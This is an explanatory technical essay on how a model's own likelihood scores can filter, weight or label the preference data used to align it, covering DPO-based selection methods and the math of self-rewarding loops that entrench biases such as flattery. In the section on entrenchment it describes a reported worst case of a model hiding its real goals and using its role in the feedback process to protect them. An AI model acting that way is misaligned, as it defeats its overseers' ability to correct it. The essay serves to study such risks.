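# Feedback loops when a model scores the data that will align it

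## How a model comes to score its own alignment data

Companies train chat assistants in stages. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate examples of good answers. Finally, in preference training, it learns from comparisons that each mark one of two answers as better. Developers rely on preference training for much of what they call alignment, meaning that the assistant behaves as they intend.

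In the original design, people compare answers. Someone must also decide which answers they should compare, which comparisons are good enough to keep and how much each one should count. Some recent methods give part of this work to the model, using the probabilities it assigns to text to filter the comparisons, weight them, or even replace the human judgment. This can create a feedback loop, because the model's existing habits then help determine the data meant to change them.

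### Likelihood, preference pairs and the DPO loss

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the model's likelihood for that response. These products become tiny as responses get longer, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.09 and a log-likelihood of about −2.41.

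Each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so long responses tend to have lower likelihoods than short ones. Many methods correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities over tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average. In the example it is about 2.2, equivalent to choosing among slightly more than two equally probable tokens at each step. Low perplexity means that the text is predictable to the model, and fluent text can have a very low perplexity even when it is false.

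Researchers call the model being trained the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, so generating an answer means drawing a sample from that distribution. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to learn from such pairs, first trains a separate reward model to give any response a numerical score, then adjusts the policy so that its responses score well.

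Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from the standard RLHF objective: maximise reward, minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is a fixed checkpoint (a saved version of the model), usually the one from which preference training starts. The best policy for this objective has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescales so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation round, so that the reward follows from the policy. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, the reward is

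$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, x the prompt and y the response. This quantity is the implicit reward. The reward gap, g, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(g),\qquad g=\hat r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-\hat r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}),$$

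averaged over the dataset, where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words: the loss is small when training has raised the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by more than the rejected one, and large when the reverse has happened.

The reference model therefore serves as a baseline as well as an anchor. Implicit reward measures how much more probable a response has become since the start of training, so it can rank two responses in the opposite order from their likelihoods. On the first step of training, the policy and the reference model are identical and every reward gap is zero, so a method that scores data by implicit reward needs a model that has already had some preference training.

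A growing gap between the chosen and rejected responses also doesn't guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. The appendix to *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) lists three ways for the gap to widen: the chosen response becomes more likely, the rejected one becomes less likely, or both become less likely but the rejected one more so.

Under the DPO loss, the strength with which each pair pushes the policy is proportional to σ(−g). A pair with a gap of zero gets a weight of 0.5. If the implicit reward already agrees with the label by a gap of 2, the weight is 0.12, and if it disagrees by the same amount, the weight is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. Plain DPO thus gives more weight to corrective pairs, those whose correct label contradicts the ranking of the scorer (whichever model's likelihoods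 select, weight or label the data). It favours pairs with a wrong label just as strongly, because the formula does not depend on whether a label is correct, and it can only give weight to pairs that are in the dataset.

### Four places where the likelihoods can enter

In the DPO paper's pipeline, a developer samples two responses per prompt from the reference model, has people label them, and minimises the loss. A developer with a hundred thousand prompts might have money for only ten thousand labels.

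When labels are scarce, the model's own uncertainty can help decide what to label. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) rank prompts by how widely the policy's answers vary and generate pairs of responses to the top-ranked prompts. They then request labels for the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, retrain from the original weights on all the labels collected so far, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out. The method is intended for human labellers, but the experiments used GPT-4 instead.

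After the pairs are labeled, the developer may want to discard some of them. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) train six auxiliary models from the same starting checkpoint, each on a random half of the data, and use each to compute the DPO loss on the other half. The method drops pairs with a high average loss as too difficult. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, it keeps the easiest half.

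Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank pairs by nearly the same quantity but keep those with the smallest gaps instead of the largest. Their scorer is usually a different model from the one they train, which weakens the feedback, although two models with similar training may well share their errors.

A less drastic option is to keep every pair but change how much each one counts. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each pair's loss by the current policy's probabilities for both responses, adjusted for length and for the policy's general level of confidence. Pairs of responses that the policy would hardly ever write then have little influence.

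Last, the likelihoods can supply the labels. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model that has been through one round of DPO. The model generates several responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become the chosen and rejected responses. DPO on these new pairs produces the next model, and the process repeats. No person reviews the new pairs, though training also uses some of the original preference data. Other methods get their labels by prompting the model to judge its own answers.

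A developer who avoids all four still selects by likelihood if the responses come from the policy, because people can only compare responses that the policy produces. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail badly. In their example there are two possible responses, and the reference model gives the better one a very small probability. DPO then alternates between sampling, correct labelling (up to ordinary random variation in preferences) and retraining. For up to ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, there is a fixed chance that every policy in the sequence stays clearly short of the best one. At β = 0.01, this is about 134,000 rounds. The number describes a worst case on a toy problem and shouldn't be applied to real training runs. But the same mechanism can operate without a biased labeller, because labels can't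 favour a good response that is never sampled.

### Why developers do it

Labeling data with a model costs less than paying people to do it. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a human comparison of two summaries cost about $0.67 and a GPT-4 label $0.06, at the prices of the time and excluding the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. Likelihood scores are also cheap, since a model can score an existing response without generating any text. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) add a longer-term reason for using model scores: where models approach human ability, human feedback may carry too little information to improve them further.

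Human labels are also noisy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reports that researchers have observed noise above 20% in many preference datasets. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, and the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If labels are that unreliable, a decent model's strong disagreement with a label is some evidence that the label is wrong.

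The third reason is fit between the data and the model. Gao and colleagues argue that some correct pairs are too difficult for a given model, and that training on them harms it. Across three sizes of model from one family, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for the smallest (3 billion parameters) to 81% for the largest (14 billion). To test whether the difficult pairs were just mislabelled, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40%, and performance did not recover. This is decent evidence that most of those labels were correct, but a sizeable minority could still have been wrong, because reversing all the labels spoils the correct ones while fixing the wrong ones. For Zhou and colleagues, fit is a matter of style and source. A policy learns less well from pairs that other models wrote, so it makes sense to favour pairs that resemble its own output.

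### Entrenchment, blind spots and drift

An early statement of the worry is *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. It argues that fine-tuning a model on its own outputs could amplify whatever failures of alignment or capability the model started with. The post discusses three papers from 2022 in which models supplied training signals for models. One of them, on self-improvement, uses a method close to selection by likelihood. The model answers the same question many times and is then trained on the reasoning that leads to the majority answer. As precedent, the post cites older work on semi-supervised learning, including a 2020 study in which naively training image classifiers on their own labels hurt performance. The worst case it describes is a model that hides its real goals and uses its place in the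 feedback process to protect them.

The author also concedes that recent experiments on language models had found "more benefit than harm" in model-driven feedback. The post's prediction therefore came from a neighbouring field and went against most of the evidence at the time. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes much the same claim, that biases may be amplified when one model both generates and judges, but the work it cites is about models that train on earlier models' output, not models that judge.

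"Amplify" can refer to at least three separate problems. One is entrenchment, in which an existing bias survives training because the data that would correct it are dropped or given little weight. Similarly, a restaurant owner who can't taste that his soup is too salty, and who throws away comment cards he finds unreasonable, will throw away the ones complaining about salt.

A hypothetical example shows why dropping pairs where the scorer disagrees with the label is still tempting. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, the scorer ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and the two kinds of error are independent. The scorer then disagrees with the label on 32% of pairs, and dropping them cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 6%. But half of the dropped pairs had correct labels, and these are all the pairs in the dataset that could have corrected the scorer's errors.

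A blind spot is an error the scorer makes confidently, so its own scores do not reveal it. Selecting data by uncertainty alone therefore leaves out the examples whose labels would expose the error. Muldrew and colleagues chose pairs with large differences in implicit reward partly to avoid this problem, because labels on those pairs will show if the policy is confident and wrong.

Drift is a tendency that grows from round to round even though no outside signal favours it. If a voice-typing service mishears one regional accent, for example, people with that accent may stop using it. The next version then learns from fewer of their recordings and mishears them more. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites mathematical models of this kind of loss.

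Response length is a plausible example of such a loop in language models. When Chen and colleagues used raw implicit rewards to select preferred responses, the chosen responses in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They attribute this to human labellers' preference for long answers, which the model had learned in the first round of DPO. They argue that each further round would reinforce the bias, though the 1,031-character difference comes from one round's data and doesn't show that the bias compounds. For this reason they added a per-character penalty, which brought the average difference to −21 characters.

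Drift requires more than one round, and many of the methods above have only one. In one-pass selection, the developer scores the data once, before a single training run, as Gao and colleagues do. In a closed loop, the trained model generates or scores the data for the next round, as in the method of Chen and colleagues. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction between one-shot scoring and iterative re-scoring, and point out that scores computed once can become outdated as the model changes. Some methods fall between the two. In the method of Zhou and colleagues, the weights on the data change with the policy throughout a single run, but the responses and labels stay fixed. Muldrew and colleagues run a loop in which the policy writes the responses and picks the questions, while an outside source provides the answers.

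Evidence about single-pass filtering does not settle how a loop will behave, or vice versa. A filter can raise a model's scores after one pass even if it removed the few pairs that would have stopped a small bias from growing over five rounds, and a single-pass experiment cannot detect this. In loop experiments where the same policy writes the responses, ranks them and then trains on the ranking, a decline in quality does not by itself show whether the writing or the ranking caused it.

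## The scoring rules, and which preference pairs each one keeps

### Computing the reward gap

Most rules that filter preference data by a model's own scores rely on one number, the reward gap g. Computing it takes four log-likelihoods per pair, two from the scorer and two from the reference model:

$$g=\beta\Big[\big(\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)\big)-\big(\log\pi(y_r\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

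where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Suppose that β is 0.1, and that the reference model gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −120 and the rejected one −100. After some preference training, the scorer gives both of them −110. The chosen response has gained 10 and the rejected one has lost 10, so g is 0.1 × 20, or +2. By this measure the scorer agrees with the label, although it is still just as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

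Both differences in the formula are zero until preference training begins, so g gives every pair the same score at first, and each method needs a trained scorer. Gao and colleagues train scorers for this purpose. Qi and colleagues use a finished model and its checkpoint from just before preference training. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) has no aligned model in the first round, so it trains on the whole dataset then and starts filtering in the second.

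Subtracting the reference model also means that g reflects biases the scorer picked up in preference training more than those it had before. Suppose the reference model already flatters users, and preference training makes flattery neither more nor less likely. A pair whose preferred response is the less flattering one then has a gap near zero, however much the model flatters. The gap turns negative only if preference training has shifted the model further towards the flattering response.

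### The weighting built into DPO

For a single pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(g). Its derivative with respect to g is −(1 − σ(g)), which equals −σ(−g). The reference model stays fixed during training, so a change in the policy's parameters θ affects g only through the policy's own two log-likelihoods. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\sigma(-g)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

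The term in brackets sets the direction of the update, which makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−g) is the weight described earlier. Rafailov and colleagues annotate it "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", which assumes the label is correct.

The weight σ(−g) equals 1 − e^(−loss), so sorting pairs by loss or by weight gives the same order, and sorting by the gap g gives the reverse. A filter that discards high-loss pairs therefore discards the ones DPO would weight most heavily. A loss above log 2, about 0.69, means the gap is negative.

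Weighting pairs by the policy's own scores has little effect at first, because all the weights start at 0.5. For a gap to reach +2 at β = 0.1, the chosen response's log-likelihood has to rise by 20 relative to the rejected one's. At β = 0.01, the value that Gao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues use, it has to rise by 200. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) shows that a pair with gap g has a weight of about ½ − g/4 when the policy is close to the reference model, and treats the weight as roughly constant. Filtering is far more abrupt, since a dropped pair has zero weight throughout training.

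### Rules that keep pairs with large gaps

Gao and colleagues based their method, Selective DPO, on the observation that models learn preference pairs in much the same order across training runs. In 40 runs, covering four models and ten subsets of the training data for each, they recorded the training step after which the gap stayed above 0.4 for each of 300 held-out pairs. Finding that step requires evaluating the model repeatedly during training, so they looked for a measure of difficulty that takes less compute. The DPO loss on held-out pairs correlated closely with the step, at about 0.92 to 0.93.

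The six auxiliary models come from three random splits of the dataset, with one model trained on each half, so every pair gets three held-out losses. Gao and colleagues average the three, drop the pairs with the highest averages and train the final model on the rest, from easy to difficult. The order seems to matter little, since shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well.

The scorers rate only pairs they haven't trained on, so the held-out loss measures how well the rest of the dataset predicts a pair's label. A model that had trained on the pair might have memorised the label, right or wrong. If thousands of pairs penalise flattery, both halves will contain plenty of them, so the scorers should learn to predict their labels and the filter should keep them. A few dozen such pairs, scattered through a dataset that otherwise rewards flattery, should end up with high losses, so the rule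 is most likely to discard corrections that are rare.

Averaging losses rather than gaps also penalizes pairs on which the scorers disagree. Three gaps of zero give a mean loss of 0.69. Gaps of +3, 0 and −3 also average zero, but their mean loss is 1.26, because a gap of −3 raises the loss much more than a gap of +3 lowers it.

SeRA also keeps large gaps. Ko and colleagues divide g by β, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and call the result the implicit reward margin. From the second round on, they compute the margin of every original pair and keep the top 70%. In the standard setting, they replace the other 30% with pairs that the policy wrote and ranked itself. Each round uses the latest policy as the new reference model, so the margins in later rounds measure only what the last round or two of training changed. Unlike the scorers in Selective DPO, SeRA's scorer has already trained on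 the original pairs, so a wrong label that it has memorised can have a large margin.

Their reason for dropping pairs with small margins is that neural networks learn clear patterns first and memorise noise later, so these pairs are more likely to have noisy labels or to teach an accidental feature such as length. Ko and colleagues also point out that DPO treats every label as certain, even where people would split 60 to 40, and that fitting such a label closely moves the model's estimate away from the true preference. They bound the risk of misranking by a sum that includes the distance between the estimate and the true preference, and argue that training on clear-cut pairs keeps this distance small.

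That is a good reason to leave out ambiguous pairs, if the margin measures ambiguity. But a scorer that is confidently wrong about a pair gives it a very low margin even when almost everyone would agree on the better response, and the filter drops that pair along with the ambiguous ones.

### Rules that keep pairs with small or negative gaps

Qi and colleagues select difficult pairs by keeping the 10% with the smallest gaps. In their main experiments, the scorer is a Llama 3 model that has been through several rounds of preference training, and the reference model is its supervised checkpoint.

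They justify this with the gradient. The weight σ(−g) is ½ at a gap of zero and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, so pairs with large gaps contribute little to training. They also point out that the scorer is most uncertain about which response is better at a gap of zero, where a label carries the most information. Both arguments cover only part of the update, since the length of the bracketed vector in the gradient also varies between pairs, but they are reasonable for gaps of zero or more.

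When the gap is negative, the two arguments no longer agree. As the gap falls further below zero, the weight keeps rising towards 1, as the paper's equations show, even though one of them gives ½ as the maximum. Uncertainty falls, however, because the scorer becomes more confident that the label is wrong. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps "undesirable" and limit the rest of their argument to data without them, but their algorithm doesn't remove them. According to a footnote, it ranks pairs by the signed value of the gap, not its absolute value, so the most negative gaps come first.

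At a 10% selection rate, if the scorer disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, every selected pair has a negative gap, and the subset leaves out the borderline cases that the uncertainty argument recommends. In the hypothetical dataset described earlier, the scorer disagreed with 32% of the labels, and half of those were wrong. Half the labels in a subset drawn evenly from these disagreements would therefore be wrong, compared with 20% in the full dataset.

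Long responses have an advantage under this rule, because g sums contributions from every token and can reach more extreme values over a longer text. The difference was modest on one dataset, where the chosen responses in the selected pairs averaged 2,198 tokens, against 2,057 overall. Selecting by length alone gave worse results.

Qi and colleagues warn that a biased scorer may pass its biases on to the selected data. The more direct effect of signed ranking should be the opposite, because it puts the pairs that contradict the scorer first. Training on those pairs should work against the scorer's biases, but also against its correct judgments where the labels are wrong. Whether this helps the model being trained depends on whether that model has the same biases.

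Zhang and colleagues also look for pairs that the model gets wrong, but they leave out the reference model. Their score, which they call preference perplexity, is

$$\text{PFP}=\log\pi(y_r\mid x)-\log\pi(y_c\mid x).$$

A high value means that the current policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. The policy writes both responses, a separate reward model ranks them, and the method favours the pairs with the highest values. To avoid writing responses to every prompt, the full version groups prompts into clusters, estimates each cluster's average from a sample, and adds a bonus for clusters it has rarely visited.

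Preference perplexity relates to the gap through

$$\text{PFP}=\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)\big]-\frac{g}{\beta}.$$

The bracket is the reference model's leaning towards the rejected response, and g/β is how far preference training has moved the policy away from that response. In the numerical example at the start of this section, both are 20, so preference perplexity is zero while g is +2. Preference perplexity can therefore detect a bias that existed before preference training, which g cannot do if training left the bias unchanged. Preference perplexity also works from the first step.

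The derivation has a gap, though. If the weight is treated as a constant ½, the DPO gradient is β/2 times the gradient of preference perplexity. Zhang and colleagues infer that pairs with a higher preference perplexity produce larger gradients, but the value of preference perplexity doesn't determine the size of its gradient. In a toy model with one adjustable score for each complete response, the gradient has the same length at every preference perplexity. The rule is better understood as a sensible heuristic for finding pairs where the policy is more likely to write the worse answer.

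It also mixes error with length. If every token contributes −1 to the log-likelihood, a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200 give a preference perplexity of +100, and swapping the lengths gives −100. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave out length normalisation so that the score covers the whole response. As a result, other things being equal, the rule favours pairs whose chosen response is the longer one.

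They criticise SeRA for selecting pairs that the model has already learned, which hardly change it. DPO gives a pair with a gap of +2 a weight of 0.12, which supports the criticism. But Ko and colleagues would expect the pairs at the other end of the ranking to be very noisy.

### Weighting by likelihood

In WPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, the loss for a pair carries a weight w for each response:

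$$\mathcal L_{\text{WPO}}=-\,w(x,y_c)\,w(x,y_r)\,\log\sigma(g).$$

In the thought experiment behind this idea, the policy repeatedly writes two responses to a prompt, and the pair is kept only if the dataset already contains it with a label. With unlimited repetitions, each pair would appear in proportion to the product of its two likelihoods under the policy. Weighting the existing pairs by that product imitates training on the policy's own output without generating new responses.

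The raw products are minuscule and vary enormously, which is one reason why Zhou and colleagues adjust them for length and confidence. Their default weight is

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac1{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right),$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response, y_t is its t-th token, and v runs over the vocabulary. The denominator is the probability that a token sampled from the policy would have on average. If the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.46, and the three tokens score 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. Without this correction, even the policy's own writing would get low weights wherever many continuations are plausible.

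The weights change with the policy, but the gradient treats them as constants. Otherwise training could lower the loss just by making the responses in difficult pairs less probable.

WPO's weights don't involve the reference model, so they need no preference-trained scorer. They also don't depend on the label, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves the product unchanged. WPO's weights therefore don't favour pairs that contradict the policy, but DPO's own weight σ(−g), which remains in the loss, still does.

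The weighting risks entrenching the model's existing style. Suppose a model writes in a gushing style, and a pair corrects this by preferring a terse expert answer that the model would almost never write. If the gushing answer has an illustrative weight of 0.9 and the terse one 0.3, the pair counts for their product, 0.27. A pair of two gushing answers counts for 0.81, three times as much. This affects corrections to a single fact less, because the weight is an average over tokens. Making one token in a hundred a hundred times less probable lowers the weight by less than 5%, whereas the same change affects g in full.

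### Four pairs under each rule

This example uses a dataset of four pairs, with gaps of +2.0, +0.2, −0.1 and −2.0. For simplicity, it assumes that all the filters use the same gaps and that each keeps half of the pairs. In practice, Selective DPO keeps 50% on UltraFeedback, SeRA keeps 70% of the original pairs, and Qi and colleagues keep 10%.

| Gap g | Loss | DPO weight | Share of total DPO weight | Gao and colleagues; Ko and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
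|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 6% | keep | drop |
| +0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 23% | keep | drop |
| −0.1 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 27% | drop | keep |
| −2.0 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 45% | drop | keep |

The two columns on the right are opposites, yet both Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues report that training on their subset usually gives better benchmark results than training on the full dataset. If Qi and colleagues ranked by absolute value, as the uncertainty argument suggests, they would keep the pairs at +0.2 and −0.1. A method that chooses the pairs with the largest reward differences for labelling would pick those at +2.0 and −2.0, because the sign of the difference is unknown until a pair is labelled.

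The table omits the methods of Zhou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues because the gaps don't determine how those methods treat a pair. The pair at −2.0 could get the largest or the smallest WPO weight of the four, depending on how probable its two responses are. Its preference perplexity depends on where the reference model started.

The DPO weights apply to a policy that has these gaps itself. A new training run from the supervised checkpoint starts with a weight of 0.5 on each pair, and the weights diverge as the policy learns some pairs sooner than others. If the policy developed these gaps, the pair at −2.0 would supply 45% of the total weight under plain DPO and none under Selective DPO or SeRA.

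### A corrective pair and a wrong label get the same score

The pair at −2.0 could have arisen in two ways. In one, a user stated a false belief, the chosen response corrected it, the rejected one agreed with it, and the scorer has learned to favour agreement. The label is then right and the pair is corrective. In the other, the labeller clicked on the wrong response and the scorer is right. The score can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on four log-likelihoods and a label, which can be identical in both. The loss, the DPO weight and the rank can't distinguish them either, since all three are functions of g.

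When a pair's label correctly contradicts the scorer, a filter that keeps pairs with large gaps removes the strongest evidence against the scorer's error and trains the next model on pairs the scorer already agreed with. This is the central mechanism of entrenchment. If the label is wrong, the same filter cleans the data. A filter that keeps pairs with low gaps preserves the corrections but also concentrates the data on wrong labels.

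A little probability shows how much depends on things the score doesn't contain. Let ε be the share of wrong labels and a the scorer's accuracy on a certain kind of prompt, and suppose the two kinds of error are independent. Among the pairs where the scorer disagrees with the label, the share that are corrective is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-a)}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-a)+\varepsilon a}.$$

When 20% of the labels are wrong and the scorer is 80% accurate, half of the disagreements between them are corrective, meaning that the label is right and the scorer is wrong. On a topic where the scorer is 95% accurate, the share is 17%, so dropping the disagreements mostly removes wrong labels. On a topic where a bias has lowered the scorer's accuracy to 30%, the share is 90%. A developer who knew the accuracy for each topic could filter accordingly, but measuring it takes labels from a source more reliable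 than the scorer.

The size of the gap helps only if the scorer's confidence is well founded. A very negative gap would then be stronger evidence of a wrong label than a slightly negative one. This fails where the scorer has a blind spot, and the most valuable corrections rank at the bottom.

In an appendix to their paper, Gao and colleagues examine three real preference pairs from each of three levels of difficulty. In one of the three pairs with the highest loss, the prompt asks for punctuation to be added to a sentence. The chosen response adds it and then describes the coast of North America at length, while the rejected response is just the punctuated sentence. Gao and colleagues consider the label wrong, which seems right. They describe the most difficult pairs in general as likely to be mislabelled, unusual in style or conceptually complex.

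Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, all three examples are correctly labelled. One is a sum with a 15-digit number, where the chosen answer is right and the rejected one is wrong. Another is a translation from Japanese into Filipino. A filter that kept the easiest half of this dataset would drop both. Nine examples are too few to establish proportions, but they show that the discarded part of a real dataset can contain both mislabelled pairs and correct, useful pairs that the scorer hasn't learned.

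Different models tend to select similar pairs, so agreement from a second model doesn't show whether the dropped labels are wrong or the models have picked up the same bias. Ko and colleagues compared the 70% of pairs that SeRA selected with each of three language models. The overlap between any two selections, measured as the pairs in both divided by the pairs in either, was at least 0.83, compared with about 0.54 expected by chance. At an overlap of 0.83, each model drops about 78% of the pairs that the other drops. All three models had trained on the same preference data, which probably accounts for some of the agreement.

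Gao and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with quality ratings from GPT-4 and from a separate reward model. The rating margins between chosen and rejected responses tended to be lower for difficult pairs, but the distributions overlapped heavily at all levels of difficulty, so the comparison was inconclusive.

SeRA's advantage over plain DPO grew when Ko and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 20% or 40% of pairs. Random swaps are a favourable test for such a filter because they are unrelated to the scorer's biases. In the formula above, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.4 while keeping the scorer's accuracy at 80% lowers the share of disagreements in which the label corrects the scorer from 50% to 27%. The filter then has more mistakes to remove and fewer corrections to lose than it would in the original data.

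## What mathematical analysis predicts about repeated self-scoring

If a model scores its data again after every round of training, even a slight preference can compound, whereas a filter that runs once can drop a correction only once. For the simplest such loop, a few lines of algebra are enough to work out what happens in every round.

### A policy rewarded for what it already finds likely

In the simplest loop, the reward for a response is the log-probability that the current policy assigns to it, with no labels or separate reward model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop to explain the success of self-rewarding language models, which grade their own answers and then train on the grades. Many real systems prompt the model for a grade, and the paper treats log-probability as a proxy for that judgment.

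In each round, the new policy π maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_t(y\mid x)\big]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),$$

where π_t is the current policy, which also serves as the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_t) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The strength of the penalty is 1/β here but β in DPO, so a larger β here means a weaker penalty.

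Putting both terms under one average gives

$$-\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+\beta}}\right].$$

Apart from a constant, this is −1/β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to π_t^(1+β). It is largest when that divergence is zero, so the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_t(y'\mid x)^{1+\beta}}.$$

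Each round raises every probability to the power 1+β and rescales. The order of the responses never changes, but the leader pulls further ahead.

Suppose β = 1 and a prompt has two possible responses, with probabilities of 55% and 45%. Squaring these gives 0.3025 and 0.2025, and rescaling puts the first response at 60%. Repeating this for three more rounds raises it to 69%, 83% and 96%. The calculation uses no outside information about which response is better. If the first response flatters the user and the second corrects a mistake, the policy still ends up flattering the user 96% of the time.

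The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, start at 0.20 and double each round. With a frozen scorer, they would grow by only 0.20 each round, and the first response would reach 73% after four rounds. Refreshing the scorer makes the growth exponential. A weaker penalty speeds it up. At a strength of 0.1, the power is 11, and the first response reaches 90% in a single round.

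A fixed reference model can stop the growth. If the penalty is always measured against the starting policy, each round's log-odds equal the starting log-odds plus β times the previous round's. The log-odds then settle at a finite value when β is below 1, and at β = 0.5 the probability of the first response never exceeds 60%. They still grow without limit if β is 1 or more.

### When an outside signal can overcome the bias

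Most pipelines contain some outside information. Suppose the reward is the log-probability plus an outside reward that is higher by d for the second response. With β = 1 and the current policy as the reference model, the log-odds l of the first response over the second become 2l − d. Subtracting d from both sides shows what happens:

$$l_{t+1}-d=2\,(l_t-d).$$

The distance between l and d doubles each round, so the outcome depends only on which of the two is larger at the start. The second response takes over if d exceeds 0.20, and otherwise the first does. Other values of β change how fast this happens but not the threshold.

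| Probability of the first response | Self-scoring only | Self-scoring, d = 0.1 | Self-scoring, d = 0.3 | Outside reward only, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Round 1 | 60% | 57% | 53% | 53% |
| Round 2 | 69% | 62% | 48% | 50% |
| Round 3 | 83% | 71% | 38% | 48% |
| Round 4 | 96% | 85% | 22% | 45% |

The two columns for d = 0.1 contain the same correct information about which response is better. Without self-scoring, this information corrects the policy's ranking by the third round, but with self-scoring, the policy grows steadily more confident in the worse response. At d = 0.3, self-scoring eventually helps, because it amplifies the correct ranking once the outside reward has reversed the wrong one.

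In the preference model behind DPO, the probability that people prefer the second response is σ(d). The threshold of 0.20 therefore means that more than 55% of people must prefer the second response, matching the policy's own 55% for the first. If the policy starts at 90% for the wrong response, more than 90% of people must prefer the other one.

Whole responses are harder to correct than this example suggests. Their log-likelihoods often differ by tens of units, sometimes only because the responses differ in length, and an outside reward of ordinary size can't offset a difference that large.

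Real training also differs from the exact update. It uses a finite sample of responses, stops before reaching the optimum, and changes the answers to many prompts at once. A correction or an error on one prompt may therefore spread to others.

### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

Fu and colleagues ask how the loop behaves with a finite number of samples. Their central quantity is the policy condition number,

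$$\kappa_t=\mathbb E_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where y_t* is the current policy's most probable response. It measures how thinly the policy spreads its probability. At 55% for the top response, it is 1.8, and at 96% it is 1.04. For longer text it can be enormous. If the top token has a probability of at most 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the top response has a probability of at most 0.9^100, and the condition number is at least 37,000.

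The first theorem concerns a single round with n self-generated samples. For some hard problems, whatever algorithm the developer uses, the new policy gives its top response a probability of ½ or less on at least about a √(κ₀ log|Π| / n) fraction of prompts, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors. Here |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce. If κ₀ is about as large as n, one round can't reliably make the policy confident. This is a worst case, and many problems will be easier.

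The second theorem covers T rounds. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-\frac{T-1}{2}}\right].$$

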